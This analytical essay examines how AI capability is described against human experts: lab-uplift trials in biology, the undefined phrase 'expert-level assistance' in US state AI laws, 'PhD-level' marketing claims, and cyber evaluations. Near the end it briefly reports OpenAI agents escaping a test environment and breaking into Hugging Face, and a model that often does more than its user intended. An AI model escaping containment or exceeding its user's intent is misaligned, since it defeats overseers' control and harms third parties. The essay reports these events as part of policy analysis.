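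| UK AI Security Institute | Non-experts | Written protocols | Leading models up to late 2025 | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible protocol |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 employees new to the laboratory | One laboratory task, three days | o1 | 3 of 5 succeeded at first with AI, 1 of 5 without |

The age of the models can't explain the largest difference, because Hong's and Zhang's participants used many of the same ones, including o3 and Claude Opus 4. Both groups were also novices. The studies differed much more in the tasks they set and the outcomes they measured. A written answer is finished once it is typed, but a laboratory task can still fail at any later step. Hong's main outcome also counted only people who completed three difficult tasks, so it missed most of the partial progress.

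The studies suggest that a novice may gain little from an expert-level system partly because novices often can't tell a good answer from a bad one. In Hong's trial, models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials for one task. The AI group sent in its first requests for materials sooner than the other group, but asked for the right ones about as often. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, told Hindustan Times (*How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*) that the models would often quickly give answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". Zhang's participants who had AI and said they were 100% confident were right about 45% of the time.

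Undetected errors add up quickly. Suppose a task depends on five decisions, and an AI system's advice on each is right 80% of the time. A novice who follows all of it gets all five right 33% of the time. A trained person who notices and corrects three in four of the errors gets each decision right 95% of the time, and all five right 77% of the time. Since both received the same advice, the difference comes from what they already knew.

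Distrusting the AI wouldn't solve this. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred to the models more tended to do better, since the models were usually better at those questions. Novices do best when they trust good advice and reject bad advice, but telling the two apart takes knowledge.

Laboratory work also requires manual and visual skills that take practice. Hong's participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, possibly because a video can show how to handle equipment or what healthy cells look like. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. In the invented example, suppose the task also needs a manual skill that a beginner gets right 30% of the time. The novice's chance of success falls from 33% to about 10%, and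 even perfect advice would raise it only to 30%. To do better than that, the novice would have to practise the manual skill.

The remaining reason is that people sometimes manage well enough without AI. In one of Zhang's tasks, the researchers gave everyone the published paper it was based on. The group without AI scored 58.2% and the group with it scored 53.4%, which is no real difference. More than half of Hong's internet-only group grew cells successfully, so even if everyone with AI had succeeded, the success rate would have been only 1.8 times as high. Good enough public sources could also explain why Amazon's model reached expert level in chemistry without producing material uplift, but the study can't confirm this.

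A trial can miss uplift if its tasks are so easy that the control group succeeds anyway, or so hard that almost nobody in either group does. Hong's core tasks were probably too hard. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, says in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that it deliberately created very challenging conditions.

### Whether the yardstick overstates danger or the trials understate it

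One reading of these results is that credential yardsticks exaggerate the danger, and the forecasts for Hong's trial support it. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*) surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. Hong and colleagues report that the overall forecast was 12% success without AI and 27% with it. The actual success rate with AI was about a fifth of the forecast 27%.

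However, the forecasters were also too optimistic about people without AI, which means they underestimated how hard the work is for beginners. They expected AI to multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is inside the trial's wide confidence interval, so the trial doesn't show that they were wrong about how much AI helps.

The trial's conditions were also easier than an attacker's. Participants had a ready-made laboratory, did not have to obtain materials, and attempted separate tasks without joining them into one project. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. This supports the view that expert-level answers alone don't turn a novice into a specialist.

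The trials may instead be too short, and their models too old, to show the danger. A determined person could practise for much longer than eight weeks, and would probably learn to use AI better than someone with four hours of training. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. They also point out that newer systems built for biology make fewer errors, and that tools that automate laboratory work could reduce the need for manual skill.

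A later analysis of the trial supports this reading. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, published in November by the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026) examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, and in the paper's example they chose the right DNA fragments where a mid-2025 model chose the wrong ones. If wrong advice caused many of the failures, the trial mostly measured a weakness that developers have since reduced. But this evidence comes from the models' answers, and no new trial with novices has tested whether better advice leads to more success.

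Newer models still make many mistakes in laboratory planning. In *BenchBench-Protocol*, Sivakumar and Singhal (2026) collected 149 changes that scientists had made to published protocols during real experiments, and asked nine models to make suitable changes. The best, Claude Opus 5, earned 59.2% of the available marks, and the others earned between 34.1% and 47.1%. Such changes are routine for working scientists. A model that gets many of them wrong would still mislead a beginner fairly often, though perhaps less often than the models in Hong's trial did.

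People with some training may gain more than either reading suggests. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) finds mixed evidence of uplift in laboratory work and says that its size may depend on what users already know. It suggests that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. These experts have hands-on skills that novices lack and can catch more of a model's errors, but the two laboratory trials recruited only novices, and Amazon's ceiling excluded graduates in the relevant subject.

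No laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have been published by early November 2026. Repeating Hong's trial with current models would show how much of the earlier failure came from bad advice, and adding a group of biology graduates would show how much came from inexperience. In the invented example, raising the accuracy of the advice from 80% to 95% would raise the novice's chance of success from about 10% to 23%, and that of someone who already had the manual skill from 33% to 77%.

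## "Expert-level assistance" in law

AI laws in three US states cover models that give "expert-level assistance" towards a CBRN weapon, but none of the laws defines "expert-level". The phrase could describe the advice itself or what people can do with it, and the difference matters because expert-level answers don't always make novices more capable.

### How the phrase became law

California acted first. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and the legislature passed a narrower one, SB 53, the following year. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk". The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than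 $1 billion in property damage.

In that incident, the model must also either provide "expert-level assistance in the creation or release of" a CBRN weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. An early draft defined "dangerous capabilities" separately, but lawmakers merged that definition into "catastrophic risk", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

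New York's legislature had already passed the RAISE Act, which concerned "critical harm" to 100 or more people. The state then replaced that definition with California's, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* describes. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same phrase about expert-level assistance. So does the version of SB 315 that the Illinois Senate approved, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* uses the phrase in its summary of the Illinois law.

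| Law | Governor's signature | In force |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027; published frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |

The California law defines 12 terms, the New York law 16 and the Illinois text 15, but none of them defines "expert", "expert-level" or "assistance". All three define a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

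### Three possible readings

The phrase could reasonably mean any of the following:

- **Quality:** the help is as good as an expert would give.
- **Result:** the help brings the user up to what an expert can do.
- **Usefulness:** the help would be useful to someone who is already an expert.

A system could answer every question about a dangerous virus as accurately as a good textbook, but in specialist language and without explaining what to do when a step goes wrong. A beginner who followed its answers would make no progress.

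On the quality reading, the system gives expert-level assistance if specialists grade only the accuracy of its answers. It would probably not meet Amazon's definition, which also requires the clarity of a good teacher.

On the result reading, the system's assistance doesn't count as expert-level with this beginner, but it might with a microbiologist from a neighbouring field. The laws don't name a user, so a developer would have to choose one. This reading also sets a very high bar, because a beginner who reached the level of a competent graduate might be able to kill 60 people but would still fall short of an expert.

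The system probably fails on the usefulness reading, since a virologist already knows what is in the textbook. A system that suggested original research ideas would pass, even if no beginner could follow them.

The quality reading fits the grammar best, because "expert-level" describes the assistance and not the person who receives it. It also doesn't make the rest of the definition redundant. The model must "materially contribute" to the deaths or damage, so even perfect answers that contribute to no harm don't create a catastrophic risk on any reading. The weakness of the quality reading is that it could exclude simple, patient coaching that gets a beginner all the way to a weapon. If a court decided that the coaching was below an expert's standard, the risk would fall outside the definition however many people might die.

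### How the exemption for public information narrows them

All three laws exclude risks from information that is "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, the kind of general-purpose AI the laws cover. California's legislature added this exemption after opponents objected to the bill.

The exemption removes most of what the quality reading would otherwise cover. If the hypothetical system's answers match a textbook that anyone can buy, they are exempt however good they are. For other systems, how much remains depends on what counts as a similar form. Suppose specialists judge 80 of a model's answers to be expert-level, of which 50 are in published manuals, 20 combine facts scattered across several papers, and 10 contain advice that nobody has published. If a similar form only requires the same facts to be public somewhere, just the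 10 unpublished answers count towards the risk. If it requires a comparable presentation, the 20 that combine scattered facts also count, making 30.

On the result reading, the exemption can cover help that makes a beginner more capable, because it depends on whether the information is accessible, not on whether this user would have found or understood it. A model's help in finding an obscure public protocol might change what a beginner can do and still be exempt. If the model also explains the protocol step by step, the developer would have a weaker case for the exemption, because the explanation may not exist anywhere else.

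The exemption matters less on the usefulness reading. It excludes help that only saves an expert time looking up public information, but new ideas are not public, so they still count.

Other AI models don't count as public sources, so a developer can't argue that its model only provides information already available from a competitor's model. But someone could post a model's answer on an open website, which is not a foundation model. Read literally, the exemption might then cover every later model that gave the same answer. The exemption covers only information, so it probably wouldn't apply to an AI agent that orders materials or runs laboratory equipment.

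### What developers take the phrase to mean

SB 53 leaves most of the interpretation to the companies. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework describing how it defines and assesses its own thresholds for catastrophic risk. According to the committee's analysis, the law sets no particular standards for these disclosures.

OpenAI published its version in May 2026. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* doesn't use the phrase "expert-level assistance". It sorts chemical and biological capabilities into three tiers, and the upper two closely follow the company's High and Critical thresholds:

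| Tier | What the model can do | Example of the help |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers little beyond public information, or gives experts minor help | General information that an expert must interpret before anyone can act on it |
| 2 | Enables novices to create known threats | Detailed information similar to talking with subject-matter experts |
| 3 | Enables experts to develop highly dangerous new threats, or completes the whole process without people | Discovery of new agents |

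The hypothetical textbook system would probably be in Tier 1, because only an expert could use its answers. Tier 2 combines the quality and result readings, because the help must resemble an expert's and enable a novice to make a weapon, although the novice doesn't have to become an expert. Tier 3 is closest to the usefulness reading but much more demanding, since the help must enable an expert to develop something new.

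OpenAI's framework also mentions a risk of more than 50 "fatalities", while the law counts serious injuries as well. OpenAI gives the fatality figure only as an example of severe harm, so the framework doesn't formally exclude an attack that injures hundreds of people and kills few. Still, a company that planned only around deaths would miss some of what the law covers.

Anthropic published its framework in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework also uses tiers. Anthropic keeps this legal document separate from its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which remains voluntary and can go further than the law.

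### Where the missing definition matters

None of the three laws bans a model for giving expert-level assistance. New York's original bill would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended law dropped that ban. Under the original bill, the exact wording of the definition of critical harm could have decided whether a company could release its model.

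Most enforcement therefore depends on whether a company follows its own framework. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported a watchdog group's claim that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws". OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity risk, so the dispute didn't test the phrase about weapons.

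The phrase has more direct consequences after an attack. Developers must report any harm that results from a catastrophic risk, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Suppose an attacker who used a model kills 60 people with a chemical weapon. If the model's help was below expert level, and the model neither acted on its own nor evaded control, the developer could argue that it doesn't have to report the attack. A cautious company would report it anyway, but a company worried about lawsuits might rely on that argument.

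Employees face a similar problem. California protects certain staff who report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticizes how much the definition of catastrophic risk requires them to show. Someone who knew that a model coached beginners well, but not that its help was expert-level, might reasonably hesitate to report it.

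Lawyers have said little about what "expert-level assistance" means, and some leave the phrase out. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes California's law as covering a model "aiding in" the creation or release of CBRN weapons. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* shortens the phrase to weapons "assistance". Both summaries make the laws look broader than they are, because their wording would also cover poor help that happened to work. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* lists expert-level assistance and mass harm as alternatives, but the laws require both.

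As of early November 2026, no regulator or court appears to have interpreted "expert-level assistance". California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, but only for "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". New York's new AI office, within its Department of Financial Services, can make rules to implement the RAISE Act, so it could probably clarify the phrase. Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. Auditors there would have to decide whether a company had assessed its catastrophic risks properly, which would be hard without deciding what counts as expert-level assistance.

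### Rules that name the person helped

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, instead defined dual-use foundation models to include those that could substantially lower the barrier for "non-experts" to design, make, acquire or use CBRN weapons. The textbook system would not meet that description if only experts could use its answers, but a system that successfully coached a beginner through the process would meet it even if the coaching impressed no specialist. The order didn't define "non-experts" either, but a tester would at least know to recruit people without specialist training.

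The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in 2025, describes the risk without naming a level of training. It refers to lowering barriers for "malicious actors" and increasing the harm they could cause. OpenAI's framework, which also serves as the company's public summary for the code, uses nearly the same words. This wording covers a malicious virologist as well as a malicious beginner. However, it does not help testers choose whom to recruit, since they cannot run a trial with a representative sample of malicious people.

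The executive order was therefore the easiest of the three approaches to turn into an experiment, but its phrase about weapons did not cover help given to experts. The state laws can cover users of any skill level, but they leave the standard of help unclear.

### Whether the law should be more precise

The best argument for a vague standard is that a precise one would have quickly gone out of date. If California had written a GPQA score into its law in 2025, all the leading models would have passed it within a year or so. "Expert-level" lets developers switch to better tests without waiting for a new law. Anthropic similarly recommends flexible standards for federal rules, so that they can adapt as the industry agrees on good practice.

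Vagueness is also less of a problem in a disclosure law than in a ban. *More on SB 53*, a post on the blog Out of Control, calls the rules on developers' conduct in the earlier SB 1047 "vague and impossible to comply with" and describes SB 53 as less onerous because it leaves them out.

But "expert-level" can go out of date too. AI models already outperform experts at troubleshooting virology experiments, so if the phrase refers to the quality of the assistance, it may soon cover nearly every leading model, just as a GPQA threshold would. It will continue to distinguish between models only if it is read as depending on what users can do with the assistance, and the laws don't require that reading.

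The stronger objection is that nobody can check a claim about expert-level assistance. Suppose two companies test equally capable models. One asks specialists to grade the answers, finds them excellent and reports a catastrophic risk. The other runs a trial with beginners, finds that the model doesn't improve their results and reports no such risk. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Because "expert-level assistance" has several defensible readings, a prosecutor would struggle to show that either company had been unreasonable.

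A modest fix would be to keep the phrase "expert-level assistance" and require each developer to publish its interpretation, the kind of user it assumes and the test it uses. Companies could still change their tests as models improve, but would have to do so openly. New York's office could probably require this under its power to consider additional publication rules, and auditors in Illinois could then check whether a company had applied its own definition.

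## Education levels in public claims and forecasts

Companies, journalists and officials also use education levels in speeches, advertisements and news stories, mostly to tell the public how fast AI is improving. They don't have to define the levels, and speakers have compared the same model with people more than ten years apart in age.

### From "specific tasks" to "anything"

A prominent early use came in June 2024, when Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, spoke at Dartmouth's engineering school. The Decoder, a news site about AI, reported that she compared GPT-3 (2020) with a toddler and GPT-4 (2023) with a smart high-school student. She expected "PhD-level intelligence for specific tasks" in the next couple of years. When the interviewer asked for a date, she said, "A year and a half, let's say."

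A columnist in the student newspaper The Dartmouth (2024) wished the interviewer had also asked what "PhD-level intelligence" meant, which was a good question. The columnist doubted that the pace would last, arguing that developers were running out of training data and would need breakthroughs in energy and computing power, but that doubt turned out to be wrong.

Murati forecast PhD-level AI for specific tasks by the end of 2025. Whether she was right depends on which tasks count. If answering hard science questions counts, AI got there about a year early, since OpenAI's o1 models were already outscoring specialists on GPQA Diamond in late 2024. If the tasks include original research, the best early candidates are the mathematical results of 2026, and she was somewhat too optimistic.

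In March 2025 The Decoder summarised a report by The Information that OpenAI had told investors about three tiers of AI agents. An agent for "high-income knowledge workers" would cost $2,000 a month, one for software developers $10,000, and a PhD-level research assistant $20,000. OpenAI expected such agents to bring in 20% to 25% of its revenue. The top price comes to $240,000 a year, which makes sense to a buyer who would otherwise hire a researcher. That buyer needs the agent to do most of a researcher's job, so charging that much implies a much broader claim about the agent's abilities than Murati made.

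At the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, Sam Altman compared using the model to talking to "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything", PBS reported. In a briefing beforehand, he said GPT-3 had felt like a high-school student and GPT-4 like a college student, according to BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*.

Murati had called the same two models a toddler and a high-school student 14 months earlier. She and Altman were probably thinking of different abilities. GPT-3 wrote fluent paragraphs, which no toddler can do, but made reasoning mistakes that few high-school students would make. Altman's version also made GPT-5's "PhD" look like the next step in a regular progression through school.

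### After the doctorate

Some people who repeat the "PhD-level" label specify what it covers. For example, the UK government's announcement of the UK AI Security Institute's trends report described systems as outperforming PhD-level researchers on scientific knowledge tests, so readers can tell that the comparison doesn't include laboratory skill.

Others apply the label loosely. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) calls Humanity's Last Exam a "PhD-level benchmark", and one of its sample questions asks for the name of Jason's maternal great-grandfather in Greek mythology. Most people with doctorates wouldn't know the answer, though a keen reader of myths with no degree might. The exam's makers received more than 70,000 submissions and automatically rejected those that AI models could answer, which left about 13,000 for experts to check. They therefore chose questions partly because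 AI models failed them, regardless of how much training a person would need.

Kevin Weil, who leads OpenAI's science team, went further in January 2026, saying that models were "no longer just better than 90% of grad students" but "really at the frontier of human abilities" (The Decoder, *OpenAI manager Weil*). His example was GPT-5.2's score of 92% on GPQA, a multiple-choice test. The previous October, he and colleagues had deleted posts claiming that GPT-5 had solved several open problems in mathematics, because mathematicians pointed out that it had found existing solutions in old papers. In January he thought that models weren't ready for groundbreaking discoveries. By September, OpenAI was announcing new results on prime numbers.

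By late 2026, OpenAI's staff were comparing models with the best scientists instead of PhD holders. On 2 November, Altman told an energy conference in Abu Dhabi that AI was mostly not as smart as "our smartest scientist" at the start of the year, but "now it's mostly smarter than them". He could have meant that AI is smarter than most top scientists, or that it is better than they are at most of their work. In the remarks quoted in The Express Tribune's *AI models mostly smarter than top scientists, OpenAI's Altman says* (2026), he didn't mention a test for either claim.

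Later that month OpenAI researcher Noam Brown promoted the company's new model GPT-6.2 Astra as surpassing top human intelligence "in some domains" for $20 a month, in a post quoted in Zvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Brown again limited the claim to specific areas, as Murati had. The price is a thousandth of the figure reported for the PhD-level agent, although a subscription and an agent that works all month are different products. On 1 December, according to ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026), Altman predicted that OpenAI's next models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, a claim that doesn't use any particular kind of person as a yardstick.

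Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’* reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". About a month later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of Tesla and SpaceX used the new term on calls with investors, while the heads of Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet kept saying "AI". The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton objected that superintelligence already has a clear meaning, which is being smarter than people. "You can't make it smarter than people just by calling it smarter than people," he said in an interview reported in Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*. A term that covers every AI system, including spam filters, can't show how capable any of them is.

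Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want AI companies to agree on limits on how far AI may exceed people, and to show that they have enough safeguards before passing each one. They suggest measuring progress with perplexity, which OpenAI calls its "closest approximation of model IQ".

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ to the *n* words that came next, its perplexity is 1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*). A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and one that gave each a probability of one in two has a perplexity of 2, so lower is better. Perplexity ranks models on a given text without using exams or degrees. But it doesn't measure how far a model is above people, so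 the companies would need another way to determine that. Altman and Brockman want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but they don't specify where it should be or who would check it.

### Criticism and replies

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said at a conference in September 2025, a month after GPT-5's launch, that it was "nonsense" to call current systems PhD intelligences, according to Tangermann's *CEO of DeepMind Points Out the Obvious*. Hassabis granted that they had "some capabilities that are PhD level", but said they still made simple mistakes in high-school mathematics and counting if someone put a question in a certain way. He also thought they couldn't spot a pattern in one subject and apply it to another, as great scientists do. He expected general intelligence to take another five to ten years and probably one or two breakthroughs.

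Hassabis's objection counts against Altman's "in anything" claim but not against Murati's claim about "specific tasks", which he accepted. So the two companies disagreed less about what the models could do than the word "nonsense" suggests. The formal argument that an uneven system has no single level supports his objection, since Altman's claim covered every subject.

Hassabis's examples are now out of date. Models that made mistakes in high-school mathematics in 2025 had successors that helped prove new theorems a year later. Weil, speaking for the company that sells GPT-5.2, also claims that the model can draw analogies from unrelated fields, which is close to the ability that Hassabis found missing. Hassabis's general complaint that models' abilities are uneven has held up better. Zvi describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems while struggling to work out what the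 user wanted it to do, and says that user feedback was mostly negative.

Other critics regard the labels as marketing. IBM's *GPT-5 wants to be your coder, tutor and thought partner* reports that PJ Hagerty of IBM, asked about the claim that GPT-5 talks like a legitimate PhD-level expert, answered, "It does not". *Авторки MIT Technology Review закликали критично оцінювати заяви про ШІ* (2026), from the Ukrainian site InternetUA, summarises a September 2026 column in MIT Technology Review, which argued that companies' claims often weaken once independent specialists check them. One of the column's examples is OpenAI's mathematics, which impressed mathematicians at first but later seemed to them less new than the press release had implied. The column also cites a joint statement in which hundreds of mathematicians warned that the industry has a commercial incentive to exaggerate.

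That incentive helps explain why companies use the broadest wording available when they launch a product. The critics aren't neutral either. Hassabis sells a competing model, and Tangermann points out that it had similar faults at the time. None of this shows whether a particular claim is true. The mathematicians' complaint deserves more weight than the others because it includes specific results that outsiders can examine.

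Defenders of the labels think the public is too slow to notice progress. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) said AI had gone from high-school student to college graduate to "mediocre Ph.D. student" so fast that people could easily miss what it meant. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* treats mathematics as the easiest way to understand how badly people have underestimated AI. Hearing "PhD-level" probably gives anyone whose idea of a chatbot dates from 2023 a more accurate picture.

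But a lay audience doesn't need the blunt version. In an interview that Versolexis transcribed, Hassabis described AI systems as perhaps PhD level at certain things and "not even high school level" at others. His description takes one sentence, uses the same familiar scale, and corrects the old impression without creating a new false one.

The labels might also change how people use AI. Tom's Guide argues that someone who thinks a chatbot is superintelligent may check its answers less carefully and more readily let it act for them, but it offers no data for this. More trust also isn't always harmful, since the novices in Zhang's study who deferred more to the models tended to do better. An experiment could test the label's effect by telling some people that a model is "PhD-level", giving others its scores on particular tasks, and comparing how often each group catches its mistakes.

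### The school ladder as a forecast

Some forecasters have used school levels to predict how capable AI will become. In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2, from 2019, to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary-school child and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. He estimated how much computing power, adjusted for more efficient methods, had gone into each model, and expected that total to grow roughly another 100,000-fold by the end of 2027. He reasoned that if the earlier growth had taken AI from preschooler to high-school student, similar growth could produce another jump of the same size, past college graduates to systems able to do the work of AI researchers.

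He was broadly right about the speed. The phrase "the same size" is the weak point because education levels have no units. The table below assumes ages of 2 for a toddler, 8 for an elementary-school child, 17 for a high-school student and 20 for a college student.

| Speaker | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | Difference in age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murati, June 2024 | Toddler | Smart high-school student | 15 years |
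| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Elementary-school child | Smart high-school student | 9 years |
| Altman, August 2025 | High-school student | College student | 3 years |

Murati, Aschenbrenner and Altman were all describing the same improvement. Adding one more jump of the same size to GPT-4 would give a 32-year-old specialist in Murati's version, a 26-year-old doctoral student in Aschenbrenner's, and a 23-year-old recent graduate in Altman's. Aschenbrenner's forecast did well because computing power and methods kept improving quickly, and the school comparison contributed little to its accuracy.

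The ladder also relies on machines learning things in the same order as people, which they roughly did in mathematics. According to Mint, OpenAI tested a model about five years ago on word problems a bright middle-school student should be able to solve. It scored 55%, while a group of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60%. In 2023 the company's best model scored 700 out of 800 on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam. High-school competitions came next, and by October 2026 an OpenAI model had solved hundreds of open research problems.

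AI models moved up through education levels in order partly because researchers gave them school exams in that order. Mathematics also suits this progression because each stage builds on the one before, and because a model can learn from answers that are clearly right or wrong. Even in mathematics, chatbots that did well on the SAT still miscounted the letter *r* in "strawberry", which a young child can count correctly.

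AI systems do not gain skills across subjects in the order people do. In November 2026, Levent Alpoge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof, completed with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Elon Musk responded that superintelligence had arrived. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports the AI researcher Yann LeCun's reply that no car could yet drive itself everywhere, a skill most 17-year-olds learn in 20 hours. He added that no robot comes close to doing what an 8-year-old can do without training.

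Other users replied that driverless cars already carry paying passengers and that the 17-year-old had 17 years of training before the first lesson. The second reply is good, but it supports LeCun's case against the ladder. People spend those years learning to see, move and predict what others will do before they start advanced mathematics. AI models started with text and reached research mathematics first. Someone using the ladder in 2024 would have expected robots to match an 8-year-old long before a machine helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

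The ladder's other assumption is that danger begins near the top. Aschenbrenner worried mainly about what would happen once AI could replace AI researchers and speed up its own development. Some events of 2026 fit this worry, such as the July attack in which hundreds of highly capable OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. But a system can also be dangerous because it combines a top expert's skill with a beginner's grasp of instructions, as in Zvi's description of Astra 6.2, which he says often does more than its user intended. Anthropic's tests had shown more than a year earlier that a system's place on the ladder is a poor guide to danger.

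### Anthropic's labels of March 2025

Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (March 2025) summarizes a year of tests on four releases of its Claude models. It describes the models as close to, and sometimes past, an undergraduate's skill in cybersecurity and an expert's knowledge of parts of biology. It concludes that they did not pose what Anthropic would consider a substantially higher risk to national security.

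The cybersecurity label came from exercises in which a player finds and exploits flaws in deliberately vulnerable software. In less than a year, Claude went from solving under a quarter of one public set to nearly all of it. Anthropic summarised this as a move from high-school to undergraduate level. But the set came from competitions for high-school students, so the result showed only that the test had become too easy for Claude. On Cybench, a harder set, Claude solved about a third of the challenges within five attempts, up from about 5% a year earlier.

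That same month Claude entered picoCTF, a contest aimed at high-school students with challenges that range from beginner to expert. Anthropic reports that it finished 297th out of 10,460 teams, which put it in the top 3% of all teams and the top 5% of the 6,533 that solved at least one challenge. Nearly 300 teams in a high-school contest did better than a system with undergraduate-level skills. "Undergraduate" was a reasonable but very rough summary of this mixture.

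In biology, Claude went within a year from scoring below world-class virologists on troubleshooting questions to scoring comfortably above them. It was still worse than experts at interpreting scientific figures. In a small study, novices with the newest model wrote somewhat better plans for obtaining a biological weapon than people without it, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

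Claude's education level in a subject did not match the danger it posed there. It had expert-level knowledge in biology, but Anthropic judged that it couldn't reliably guide a novice through the key practical steps. In cybersecurity it was only at undergraduate level, and working alone it couldn't attack a realistic simulated network of about 50 computers. With a set of tools built by researchers, however, it could follow simple instructions to carry out a serious attack in simulation, similar to a known theft of personal data from a credit reporting agency.

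Both labels went out of date quickly:

| Date | Who | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Anthropic | Claude is near undergraduate level in cybersecurity and cannot attack a simulated network unaided |
| July 2025 | Anthropic | Models are advancing towards human-level cyberattack ability in some scenarios |
| April 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | GPT-5.5 can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours |
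| September 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra is at the Critical level for cybersecurity |

The July description comes from Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025), and the institute's finding comes from Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The biology assessment changed even sooner. In March, Anthropic wrote that its models were getting closer to the threshold for stricter safeguards, and in May it applied those safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution.

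On one reading, Anthropic's labels were accurate in March 2025 and had simply gone out of date by September 2026. The company called its results early warning signs of rapid progress, mentioned the unevenness, and listed what the models still couldn't do. That list included attacking a network without help, and another company's model did something similar 13 months later.

On the other reading, the word "undergraduate" led people to expect a longer wait. A student usually needs several more years of study and work to become an expert in computer security, so a reader with that in mind would have been surprised to see a model reach OpenAI's Critical level within 18 months. The two assessments come from different companies and describe different models. The Critical level doesn't correspond to any stage of education, so nobody can say how many educational stages AI advanced between the two.

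The first reading is right about what Anthropic wrote, and the second is plausible about what a casual reader would remember, though only a survey of readers could confirm it. The scores were a better guide to future progress than the label. Going from 5% to a third on Cybench in a year multiplied the odds of solving a challenge by about 9.5. Another year at the same rate would bring the score to roughly 83%, so a reader who extrapolated from the scores would have expected models to solve most of the set by March 2026. Anthropic mentioned the speed in the same sentence as the label, writing that Claude had moved up from high-school level "in just one year", but anyone who repeated only "undergraduate level" left out this information, which would have helped people prepare.

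## Yardsticks in years of experience, working time and share of the population

Education labels have no units, but some researchers measure AI systems against people in years of experience, hours of work or the share of people who could do the same thing. Others compare systems with people on several abilities separately. A regulator would want any of these measures to change when a danger grows, and only then.

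### Years of experience

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) rates its computer-security tasks by the skill and experience a person would need to complete them. Most of the tasks require the model to find and exploit a weakness in a target system. AISI uses 70 of its 96 tasks to compare models over time, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the number of tasks at each level.

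| Level | Person | Security experience | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Someone with technical skills but little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst | Little or none | 18 |
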